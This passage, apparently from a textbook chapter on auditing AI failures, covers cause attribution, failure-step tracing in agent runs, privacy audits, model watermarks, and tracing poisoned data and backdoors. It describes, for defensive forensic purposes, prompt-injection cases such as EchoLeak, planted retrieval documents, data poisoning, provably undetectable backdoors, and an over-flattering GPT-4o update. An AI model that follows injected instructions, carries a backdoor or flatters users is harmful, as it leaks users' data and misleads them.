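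Removing one condition at a time can mislead, though. Suppose instead that the transfers and the false labels make the model miss the same payments. Either alone would cut the rate to 70 per cent, and both together cut it no further. Restoring only the labels or removing only the transfers then changes nothing, so an auditor who tested each separately would conclude that neither caused the failure. The auditor therefore also has to remove conditions in combination, which here brings the rate back to 80 per cent.

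A performance failure can result from a combination of changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts the company's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. An investigator looking for a single change to blame might not have found one.

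Too many conditions pass the counterfactual test. For example, the June failure would not have happened if the bank had never bought a computer. The ring could edit the labels because clerks shared a password, and perhaps they shared it because nobody had paid for separate accounts. A sensible rule is to keep the conditions that departed from the specification, the access policy or normal practice, and those that somebody could change. Several conditions may remain, and different people may need to act on them. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak data, for example, Ezell and colleagues suggest both better filtering of the agent's inputs and blocking websites known to carry such text.

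### Listing the candidates

Auditors can only test causes they have thought of, so several researchers have published lists. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, wrote theirs for people outside the organisation, who have only public reports to work from. It has three linked parts:

- Goals, meaning what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition;
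- Methods, meaning how its makers built it, such as with a transformer neural network;
- Failures, meaning technical causes such as concept drift (a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers) or distributional bias.

The annotator starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. Earlier incidents with the same goal suggest which methods the system probably used, and incidents with the same methods suggest what may have gone wrong. Experts advise at both stages. The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only likely.

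Pittaras and McGregor annotated 41 incidents, with an average of 3.78 failure causes each. Just over half of all their labels, including those for goals and methods, were marked as only potential, so the average counts possible causes as well as established ones. Relying on earlier incidents is also risky. If annotators with little evidence had blamed drift for past failures of fraud models, the next annotator would find drift in the records and might choose it again.

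Relying on public reports also limits how precise a label can be. Annotators using this method attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to distributional bias. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator with inside information might learn whether instructions to the human raters had biased the feedback used in training. A developer could change those instructions, but the label "distributional bias" doesn't identify anything specific to change.

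Ezell and colleagues designed their own scheme for investigators who can ask for such information. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually results from a chain of causes running from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake. For AI agents, the chain has three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the ordinary code around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The word "cognitive" here only classifies behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

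The scheme is useful to an auditor because it links each kind of factor to the records that could confirm or refute it. The table applies the scheme to the invented advisory assistant that recommended a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction.

| Hypothesis | Kind of factor | Information that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone put poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | System | Training data and the log of changes to each model version |
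| The code around the model failed to filter out hidden instructions | System | That component's own inputs and outputs |
| A retrieved document contained false claims | Contextual | The text the model received for that request |
| The payment tool malfunctioned | Contextual | The tool's version, state and error messages |
| The client's request was ambiguous | Contextual | The client's prompts |
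| The assistant saw a warning and treated it as irrelevant | Cognitive | Its reasoning text, compared with what it did next |

The last row needs care because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. A finding such as "the assistant misunderstood the warning" also explains little more than "the model was wrong". In this scheme, cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an auditor who finds one should keep investigating until they can explain what made it likely.

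Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. A system factor is that the code around the model failed to stop the malicious email or the leak. A contextual factor is the attacker's text in the inbox. The scheme also produces two hypotheses about the model's error. Copilot may have misclassified the text as a user's request, or classified it as something else and followed it anyway. Better filtering might fix the first error but not necessarily the second, and the public advisories don't show which one occurred. To find out, an investigator would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and the history of Copilot's defences.

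### Dividing a drop in performance

When a model makes thousands of similar decisions, an auditor can also estimate how much each change contributed to the failure. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this when the changes are in the data. It builds on earlier work that ranked changes by how much they altered the data. That ranking doesn't measure their effect on the model's accuracy, since a small change may greatly reduce accuracy even when a large one has no effect.

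Consider an invented hospital model. It is right for 95 per cent of younger patients (group A) and 80 per cent of older ones (group B). Younger patients make up 80 per cent of cases, so overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent.

A year later the groups are equal in size, and accuracy on older patients has fallen to 60 per cent. Overall accuracy is now

0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent.

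The hospital has lost 14.5 points. Some of the loss comes from the new mix of patients and some from the changed relation, in group B, between the patients' data and the right answer. How much each appears to cost depends on which change the auditor makes first:

| Order | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Mix, then relation | 92 to 87.5: the mix costs 4.5 | 87.5 to 77.5: the relation costs 10.0 |
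| Relation, then mix | 92 to 88: the relation costs 4.0 | 88 to 77.5: the mix costs 10.5 |

The two orders give different results because each change makes the other's effect worse. A fall in accuracy on older patients lowers overall accuracy more when there are more of them. Averaging the two orders gives (4.5 + 10.5) / 2 = 7.5 points for the mix and (10.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 7.0 points for the relation, which add up to the full 14.5.

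This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. With *n* possible changes, the share of change *d* is

share(*d*) = (1 / *n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* + *d*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

Here *S* runs over every set of the other changes, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of changes in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the effect on performance if only the changes in *S* take place. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of size |*S*|, and dividing by this number gives each size the same total weight. The shares always add up to the total drop. A distribution that didn't change gets zero, and a change that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign.

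The rule also handles the bank case, where one-at-a-time testing failed. If the transfers or the false labels alone would cut the rate from 80 to 70, and both together do the same, the rule assigns 5 points of the loss to each. But the equal split is a convention. In the hospital, 6 of the 14.5 points were lost only because both changes occurred, and no measurement could show that 3 of them belong to each change.

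The auditor never sees a hospital with the new mix and the old relation, so must estimate that figure by reweighting old cases. Each older patient in last year's data counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times, and each younger one 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the 87.5 per cent. When a change involves many variables, Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to distinguish old data from new and derive the weights from those classifiers.

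Reweighting works only if every kind of case in the new data could also have appeared in the old data. The bank's data doesn't meet this condition, because there were no instant transfers before May and so there are no old cases to reweight. The auditor has to measure performance on instant transfers separately.

The method also requires the auditor to know which variables cause which, and to have observed them all. Zhang and colleagues show why causal direction matters with a simple model that predicts *Y* from *X*. The model's error rises by the same amount whether *Y* causes *X* and the average of *Y* shifts, or *X* causes *Y* and the average of *X* shifts. But the rise should be attributed to *Y* in the first case and to *X* in the second. Data alone often can't reveal the direction, so someone who knows the subject has to supply it.

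Finally, the changes must be able to happen independently. Suppose a nearby hospital closed and sent over its older patients, who were also sicker than the usual ones. The new patient mix and the lower accuracy would have the same cause, and reporting them as two separate problems would be misleading.

Small samples add uncertainty. If the hospital's 60 per cent came from only 50 older patients, the true figure could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 per cent, and the shares would change too.

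Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from the Midwestern United States and tested it on 250 patients from the South, after removing some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference in age. The model's error, measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome), rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to age. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6 per cent, a better result than retraining on merged data from both regions. This is decent evidence that the attribution can help identify a useful repair, although they created part of the problem themselves and call the work a proof of concept.

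They also keep the model fixed, but the bank retrains it every month. The same averaging can cover a change of model if the auditor scores both models on both months' payments. In an invented example, the May model catches 80 per cent of fraud in May's payments and 72 per cent in June's, while the June model catches 74 and 60 per cent. Averaging over the two possible orders, payments changing first or model changing first, attributes 11 of the 20 lost percentage points to the payments and 9 to the retraining.

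The auditor can use these numbers to locate the change, but not to tell whether an attacker caused it. The 9 points could come from a bug in the script or from the ring's false labels. In the hospital, a new treatment could have changed what the older patients' test results mean, or somebody could have falsified their records, and the calculation would assign 7.0 points to the relation either way. An attacker could also have changed the mix by inventing some of the new patients. To determine the cause, the auditor needs the access logs and the tests for tampering described in the next section.

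*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents that ran simulations and answered numerical questions about the output. It checks whether an agent's own simulation printed the right value, whether that value reached the agent, and whether the agent then answered correctly. It uses Shapley values to divide a change in accuracy among these stages, with a separate share for answers given without seeing the value. A developer can then see whether to fix the simulation, the retrieval or the agent's reading of the result.

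### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

An auditor with a single failed run, rather than thousands of decisions, needs to find where in the run things went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings and overlooks *Demon Slayer*. That mistake leads the system to report at step 19 that the rankings have five films in common, when they have six.

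Early attempts to automate this search did badly. *AgenTracer* reports that the best reasoning models of its time generally scored below 10 per cent. The search is hard partly because later steps often look worse than the one that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A program that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed recovery attempts instead of the original mistake.

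Several methods from 2026 trace failures by following the links between steps. Deng and colleagues use a language model to map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along dependencies. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give every step an error score, then pass part of a bad step's score back to the earlier steps it relied on. They estimate that reliance from a language model's attention, which is how heavily it weights each part of the earlier text. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues use a simpler method, training a program to rank the steps of a run by their words and word fragments.

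The table gives the highest share of runs in which each method identified exactly the marked step. The researchers used different models and subsets of the runs, so the table is not a ranking.

| Failures | Source | Exact step, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 52.7 |
| Who&When, systems that an algorithm assembled | *FALAT* | 46.0 |
| | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6 |
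| Who&When, systems that people built by hand | *FALAT* | 29.1 |
| | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 34.5 |
| Who&When, 126 runs | Duan and colleagues | 37.5 |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Duan and colleagues | 27.1 |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with planted errors | Deng and colleagues | 80.3 |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 text runs with planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9 |

Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the step. Deng and colleagues named the right agent in up to 72.3 per cent of the Who&When runs. Many of these experiments used small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better.

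### Why planted errors are easier

The large gap in the table is between natural failures and failures that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the faulty step is known for certain. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, far more than experts could have labelled by hand.

Unfortunately, planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of one agent in this benchmark. In all but one, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 per cent of the time without using the text. A simple classifier that saw one step at a time, and so couldn't compare steps, found the error in all 311 runs. It also found the error in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs of another agent.

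Xu and Gao also trained language models on the labels for the first agent. The trained models scored at least 99.7 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after the error, which removed the telltale gap. Untrained models had not learned to depend on the gap and lost at most 9 points, though they had started below 60 per cent.

The two agents account for more than half of the text runs on which Duan and colleagues' program scored 90.9 per cent. The program also works from the wording of individual steps. It still scored 86.8 per cent after the researchers masked the content words and removed the task, which is hard to explain if it was finding mistakes by their meaning. When they tested it on kinds of agent absent from its training data, it found 49.0 per cent of the errors, slightly fewer than a rule that always picks the last step.

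*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting from a tool's score the score of the best rule that looks only at position, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. The program of Duan and colleagues beats that rule by about 18 points on TraceElephant and 22 on the 126 natural failures from Who&When, but does not beat it on unfamiliar agents. The program has learned something about natural failures, though much less than one would infer from the figure of 90.9 per cent. An auditor choosing such a tool should ask for its score on natural failures of an agent similar to the one being audited.

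### When the marked step is itself in dispute

Natural failures have the opposite problem, because nobody knows for certain which step was decisive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely experts agreed when labelling the 220 failures in TraceElephant. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts labelled 289 runs and differed over the failure step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start by searching the web and the other thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

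Studies also differ in how they define the step responsible for a failure. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 7. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 5. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which is step 7, because the checker could still have saved the run. Both steps are causal factors by the counterfactual test, and an auditor should report both. Some of the low scores in the table come from the marking scheme, because a benchmark that accepts only one answer counts the other as an error.

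In and colleagues go further and argue that earlier poor results came mainly from this assumption of a single right answer. When they sampled language models several times, the models identified many of the different steps that experts had chosen. This supports asking for several candidates, but a method that can give several answers also has more chances to match an expert's choice. The result doesn't show how often an auditor who followed a single answer would look in the wrong place.

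### Using the tools in an investigation

In Chen's experiments, better records helped more than any choice of prompt. The automated investigator identified the right step in 17 per cent of TraceElephant runs when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30 per cent when it also had the inputs and the description of the system. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. These results are a strong reason to log everything an agent receives.

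Causes are also harder to find when they are further from the symptom. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that search for the causes of data problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.88 when the cause was one link away to 0.67 at three links. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.38 to 0.06, and most of its wrong answers were on the right causal chain but about one link short of the cause. An auditor who gets a plausible answer from such a tool should therefore check what fed into that step. GPT-5-mini gave no cause in 60 per cent of cases, but when it named one, it was right 88 per cent of the time. An auditor may prefer this to a tool that always guesses. Silent drift, with no failed test to start from, was harder to trace. The GPT-5 models saw nearly all the evidence but often couldn't settle on one cause, and the bank was in roughly the same position in July.

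An action that the agent failed to take can also cause a failure. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and sorts the relevant steps into those that introduced the error, passed it on or made it visible, with a further category for actions the agent should have taken and didn't. If the advisory assistant never checked whether a product was licensed, no line in its log is wrong, so a tool that can only point to a line will miss the omission. A language model then proposes repairs and judges, without rerunning the agent, whether each would have resolved the complaint. This is useful when a rerun could send real payments, but it leaves the model's judgement untested.

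A shortlist of suspect steps may be the most practical output. On the 126 natural Who&When failures, the method of Duan and colleagues included the marked step in its first three suggestions in 77.8 per cent of cases, twice the rate for the first suggestion alone. These runs average only about nine steps, so three random picks would have included the marked step 34.6 per cent of the time. Longer runs would be harder, but an investigator can still start by testing the three suggestions.

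The best way to test whether a step caused a failure is to correct it and run the agent again from there. When Chen and colleagues gave their automated investigator this ability, its accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. One possible reason for the small gain is that it could only test steps it had already identified as possible causes.

As with replayed prompts, one rerun is weak evidence. If the unrepaired advisory assistant would succeed 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure) when restarted from just before the suspect step, one success after a repair could easily be chance. Ten in a row would be much more convincing, because the unrepaired assistant would manage that only about 3 per cent of the time. The resampling experiments in the 2026 case described later repeat runs for the same reason.

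## Establishing a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability

Suppose the bank's auditor retrains the model on restored labels and shows that the suspect edits helped cause the June failure. The edits may still not have been a breach, because an engineer with editing rights could have made them by mistake. To establish a breach, the auditor has to find out who changed the labels and whether the access policy allowed it, which no test of the model can show.

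Tests of the model can still point an investigator to the right records and show whether a breach had any effect.

### Leaked training data

A language model can repeat its training data word for word. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe models that memorise credit card numbers by accident and may reveal them when completing a sentence about credit cards. If a bank's assistant gives a customer what looks like a stranger's card number, the model may have invented it. Card numbers contain a check digit, but about one in ten random numbers of the right length passes that check, so passing it is weak evidence that the number is real. The auditor should look the number up in the bank's records.

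If the number is real, the auditor must still find its source. The assistant may have learned it in training, or it may have retrieved a document that this customer had no right to see. Both are breaches of confidentiality, but the bank would fix the second by correcting the document's permissions, and retraining the assistant would not help. The auditor could identify the source from the logged context window, if the bank kept it.

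Most leaks are less obvious. A membership test estimates whether a record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Two rates describe how well the test works: the *true positive rate*, which is the share of training records it labels as members, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of other records it labels as members.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a membership test flags 10 per cent of records that were in the training data and 1 per cent of those that were not. An auditor tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged records were in the data. The innocent explanation for the rest is that they resemble records the model did learn from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that membership tests also produce many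 false positives when an outsider tries to verify that a company has removed someone's data from a model. An insider can instead check whether the company retrained the model without the record.

A data owner who plans ahead can get much stronger evidence. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) altered fewer than 0.005 per cent of the tokens (words or word fragments) in a text dataset so that any language model trained on it would learn secret responses to secret prompts. The chance that a model trained on other data would match the secrets equally well was below 10<sup>−55</sup>. A match is therefore very strong evidence that someone used the dataset, but whether they had permission depends on the licence and the access records.

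### The audit bound for differential privacy

Some organisations promise a limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. The usual formal promise is *differential privacy*, which requires a training procedure to behave almost the same whether or not any single record is in the data. Papernot gives the definition. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *d* and *d*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set *S* of possible results,

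Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*]

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A looser version adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side to allow for rare exceptions.

An auditor can turn this definition into a test. Let *d* contain the record and *d*′ lack it, and let *S* be all the trained models for which a membership test answers "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate. Dividing and taking the natural logarithm (ln) gives, when δ = 0,

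ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

If the true positive rate is 10 per cent and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If the bank had claimed an ε of 1, the true positive rate could be at most about 2.7 times the false positive rate, so this result would disprove the claim. When δ is not zero, the auditor subtracts it from the true positive rate before dividing by the false positive rate.

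The rates are estimates. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the test returns "member" for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least about 1.5. This disproves a promise that ε is at most 1, but not a promise that it is at most 2. Training a small fraud model 2,000 times may be feasible, but training a large language model that many times is not. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say such after-the-fact audits take a lot of computation, though they think privacy calculations made during training could benefit from external checks.

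An audit can refute a privacy promise but can't confirm one, because it gives only a lower bound on ε. When a membership test does no better than guessing, the bound is ε ≥ 0, which is always true, and a better test might give a higher one.

A refuted promise shows that the training procedure fell short of its specification and that the model may have a vulnerability, but there is a breach only if somebody unauthorised has obtained the information. Papernot suggests logging queries that match training records exactly or closely, because a burst of them could indicate a membership attack. A burst could also come from an engineer testing the model on old payments, or from customers asking about their own. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no way to identify such attacks while they were happening, since the queries can look just like ordinary use.

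### Copied models and exposed credentials

If someone downloads a model's files without permission, the storage logs may show it, and a copy found elsewhere will have the same hash unless the thief has altered it. Someone can also copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the answers, which is harder to establish. One detector that Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss flags unusual distances between a user's queries, but it fails when the copier uses public data that resemble normal traffic.

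An owner may therefore have to start from a suspicious rival model. Similar answers prove little, because two good models should usually agree. Similar mistakes are also weak evidence because, as Papernot notes, different models often share many errors.

A *watermark* is better evidence. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to some secret inputs, then tries those inputs on the suspect model. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs with ten possible answers each, and an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching the odd answer to each. If the matches are independent, it would match 15 or more only about once in 100 billion tries. The owner must have given the secret inputs to someone else beforehand, though, or they could have searched for inputs to which the suspect model happens to give odd answers.

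Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite research showing that a watermark may not survive when a model is copied through queries. They describe two alternatives. The owner can keep detailed training logs, including intermediate versions of the model, that a trusted third party can reproduce. The owner could also show that the suspect model learned from a particular dataset, which helps only if nobody else had that dataset. All of these methods provide evidence of where a model came from, but a former partner may have had a licence to copy it, so the auditor also needs to see the contracts.

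Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in, can leak through training data, prompts, logs or an agent's messages. A string in an assistant's output that looks like a key may be invented, or may be a dummy key copied from a programming manual. The auditor should ask whoever issues the keys whether this one exists and what it gave access to, and should not try it out. If the key was live and an unauthorised person could read the message, the auditor should then find out whether anyone did. Later logins from an unfamiliar address suggest misuse, but they could also come from an employee who was travelling.

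### Tracing behaviour to poisoned training data

Poisoned training data may show up as a general fall in accuracy or, with a backdoor, as one strange mistake in a model that otherwise works well. Tracing tools start from the mistake and search the training data for the examples that caused it.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) traces a model's mistake to poisoned training examples by elimination. Its tool groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" one group. If the model still makes the mistake, the tool discards that group and repeats the process until only the examples responsible remain. In one image experiment, the model's loss for the attacker's chosen label was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91 per cent confidence in the wrong answer. The loss stayed low, at 0.02, when the model unlearned a clean group,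 but rose to 6.91, or about 0.1 per cent confidence, when it unlearned a poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples the tool identified as responsible were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. Attackers who knew about the tool could weaken it only slightly, and disguising their data made their attacks less successful.

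Shan and colleagues also tested whether the tool would wrongly report poisoning when a mistake had another cause. An ordinary mistake usually changes when the model unlearns any large part of its data, so the tool can't discard either of the first two groups, and it stops. They tested it on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets, and on 2,000 inputs that attackers had manipulated after training. The tool never wrongly reported poisoning, which is encouraging, but zero errors in 500 ordinary mistakes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a bank that ran 10,000 ordinary mistakes through the tool could get 60 false reports of poisoning.

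The results also do not carry over well to other kinds of data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that this tool does worse on unbalanced training data, and fraud data are very unbalanced because most payments are genuine. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that complete programmers' code, where it missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned examples.

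Gao and colleagues built a tool called CodeTracer for that setting. A programmer reports an unsafe completion, and a language model writes a structured description of what makes it unsafe. A second program finds the 500 training files with the most similar code. The language model then checks each one for the same unsafe logic. In tests of eight attacks on three kinds of code, with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. Each trace took under a minute and cost about 33 cents.

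In one test CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files, which Gao and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 0.00 because 40 is a tiny share of 80,000 files. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer looks for unsafe code, which programmers often write without meaning any harm. An auditor could use its output as a list of files to check, but would need each file's history before accusing a contributor.

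Other methods look inside the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, fine-tuned a language model on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones, then traced the model's harmful answers back to the harmful examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. The provider of the advisory firm's assistant would still need its access logs to find out who had added such examples.

Tracing by resemblance may also miss the examples responsible for a behaviour. CodeTracer relies on those examples looking like the behaviour, but Bouaziz and colleagues taught their models secret responses that never appeared in the training data. They did this to protect datasets and did not test it against CodeTracer. Still, finding nothing similar in the training data does not show that the data are clean.

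### Finding the contributor

In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model together. Each trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. An auditor who suspects poisoning then has to identify a participant, since the server never receives the individual records.

Jia and colleagues score each participant by how much its changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This method can implicate honest participants. Suppose 20 banks train a model to classify types of fraud, and one of them sees far more card fraud than the others. Its changes will push the model towards the answer "card fraud" in general, so it will score highly whenever the model wrongly gives that answer.

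Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, using an unrelated input with the same label. The honest bank scores high on both, because it has taught the model a lot about card fraud. An attacker who wants one particular payment misclassified scores high on the first and low on the second. Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five datasets. The method works only if the server saved the intermediate models and the participants' changes during training, so here too the evidence has to be saved before the incident.

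*UTrace* (2024) tested tracing mainly with ten data owners and ten kinds of attack. Its method can produce either a list of accused owners or a ranking of all owners. A ranking should be interpreted carefully, because some owner comes first even when none of them did anything wrong.

Using data to assign blame to people is also open to abuse. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a mistake that the tool would trace to an innocent data provider, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could fabricate a report of an unsafe completion. Both recommend that a person review the result. Shan and colleagues add that assigning blame fairly requires trustworthy records of where the data came from.

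### Tracing answers to documents and prompts

An assistant can also misbehave because of text it has just processed. The auditor then looks for the cause in the documents the assistant can retrieve or the passages already in its context window.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI because someone planted false documents. The paper's tool, RAGOrigin, sorts the stored documents by how closely they match the question and divides them into batches. It repeats the question with each batch and stops when enough batches no longer produce the false answer. It then scores each document in the batches it has tried by how highly the system's search ranks it, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it makes the false answer more likely. It averages these scores and separates the documents into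 two groups, without needing to know how many are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout.

The tool works because a poisoned document must be easy to retrieve and must influence the answer. An outdated document written in good faith can do both. If OpenAI changed its chief executive tomorrow, articles naming the current one would produce a wrong answer and would probably score highly. Zhang and colleagues restrict the main problem to errors that poisoning caused, so an auditor has to rule out honest errors separately, starting by checking the store's edit history.

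Prompt injection is similar, except that the planted text contains an instruction. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes an attacker who hides such an instruction in three consecutive product reviews, so that a language model summarising the reviews reports poor quality. The tool is meant to find those three reviews. *AttnTrace* (2025) addresses the same problem for long contexts and covers false information as well as instructions. One of its examples is hidden text that makes a model write a favourable review of a scientific paper.

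*PIShield* (2025) points out that such tools generally assume someone has already established that malicious text influenced the output. That is a large assumption for an auditor, because legitimate text can cause the same behaviour. A summary may mention poor quality because customers thought the product was poor, and an assistant may forward a file because a colleague's email made a proper request for it. Replaying the request without the suspect passage shows only whether that passage caused the behaviour. Whether the passage was an attack depends on what it says, who wrote it and whether they tried to hide it.

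A successful injection isn't always a breach of integrity in the narrow sense of an unauthorised change. Anyone may email the advisory firm, so the arrival of a hostile email in its inbox is not an unauthorised change. Confidentiality is lost if the assistant follows the email's instructions and sends out a client's records, and integrity is lost if it alters a payment that the sender had no authority to alter. The auditor should therefore look for the breach in what the assistant did next, which the tool-call log should show. But if someone plants a false document in the firm's own store without permission, that is a breach immediately, even if the assistant never retrieves the document.

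### Exhausted resources and ordinary overload

Loss of availability is usually the easiest to notice, but its cause is harder to establish. *Odyssey*, a MITRE Corporation report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), says that an attack violates availability when it makes a model unacceptably slow or stops it altogether.

Two inputs of the same size can take a learned system very different amounts of time and energy to process, a weakness that a simple count of requests won't reveal. Winder and colleagues describe *sponge* attacks, in which someone deliberately sends inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these from attacks that cut a system off from the data it needs. Either attack could stop the bank's model from scoring payments.

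In the following invented example, the advisory firm's computers can do 600 seconds of processing a minute.

| Situation | Requests a minute | Processing time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 2 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Payday rush | 350 | 2 seconds | 700 seconds |
| Faulty software update | 100 | 7 seconds | 700 seconds |
| A few expensive inputs | 90 ordinary, 10 expensive | 2 seconds; 52 seconds | 700 seconds |

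Clients see the same slow service in the last three rows. The firm can tell the causes apart if it logs each request's processing time, length and account. During a rush, the number of requests rises and the time for each stays about the same. After a faulty update, familiar requests become slower, which the auditor can confirm by running them on the old version. If the cause is inputs that need heavy computation, a few requests use most of the processing time, and they should be slow on the old version too.

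Inputs that take a lot of compute can have innocent explanations. A client may have uploaded a 900-page annual report, or an agent may have got stuck and sent the same difficult request repeatedly. An attack is more likely if the inputs make no sense as real work, if they come from newly opened accounts, or if the sender changes them whenever the firm blocks one. A flood of requests that each take little compute can also be an attack, so auditors need to check the accounts behind a payday rush.

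The auditor can record a loss of availability before resolving any of this, once the records show that authorised users could not use the system when they needed it. If the service was slow, the response times in the specification help the auditor decide whether it was slow enough to count as a loss of availability.

A loss of integrity can also cause a loss of availability. Papernot gives the example of a network controller that relies on a model to detect intruders. If the model's output is unreliable, the whole network may become unavailable. An auditor who examines only the outage would miss the tampering that caused it.

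### What testing a model cannot prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test, however thorough, is sure to reveal every backdoor. In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest contractor to train a model.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a contractor can add a backdoor to any model. Only inputs carrying a valid digital signature trigger it, and nobody else can forge that signature. An auditor who can only send queries has no feasible way to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as almost all cryptographers believe. It doesn't cover an auditor who can read the model's internals, where the signature check might be visible.

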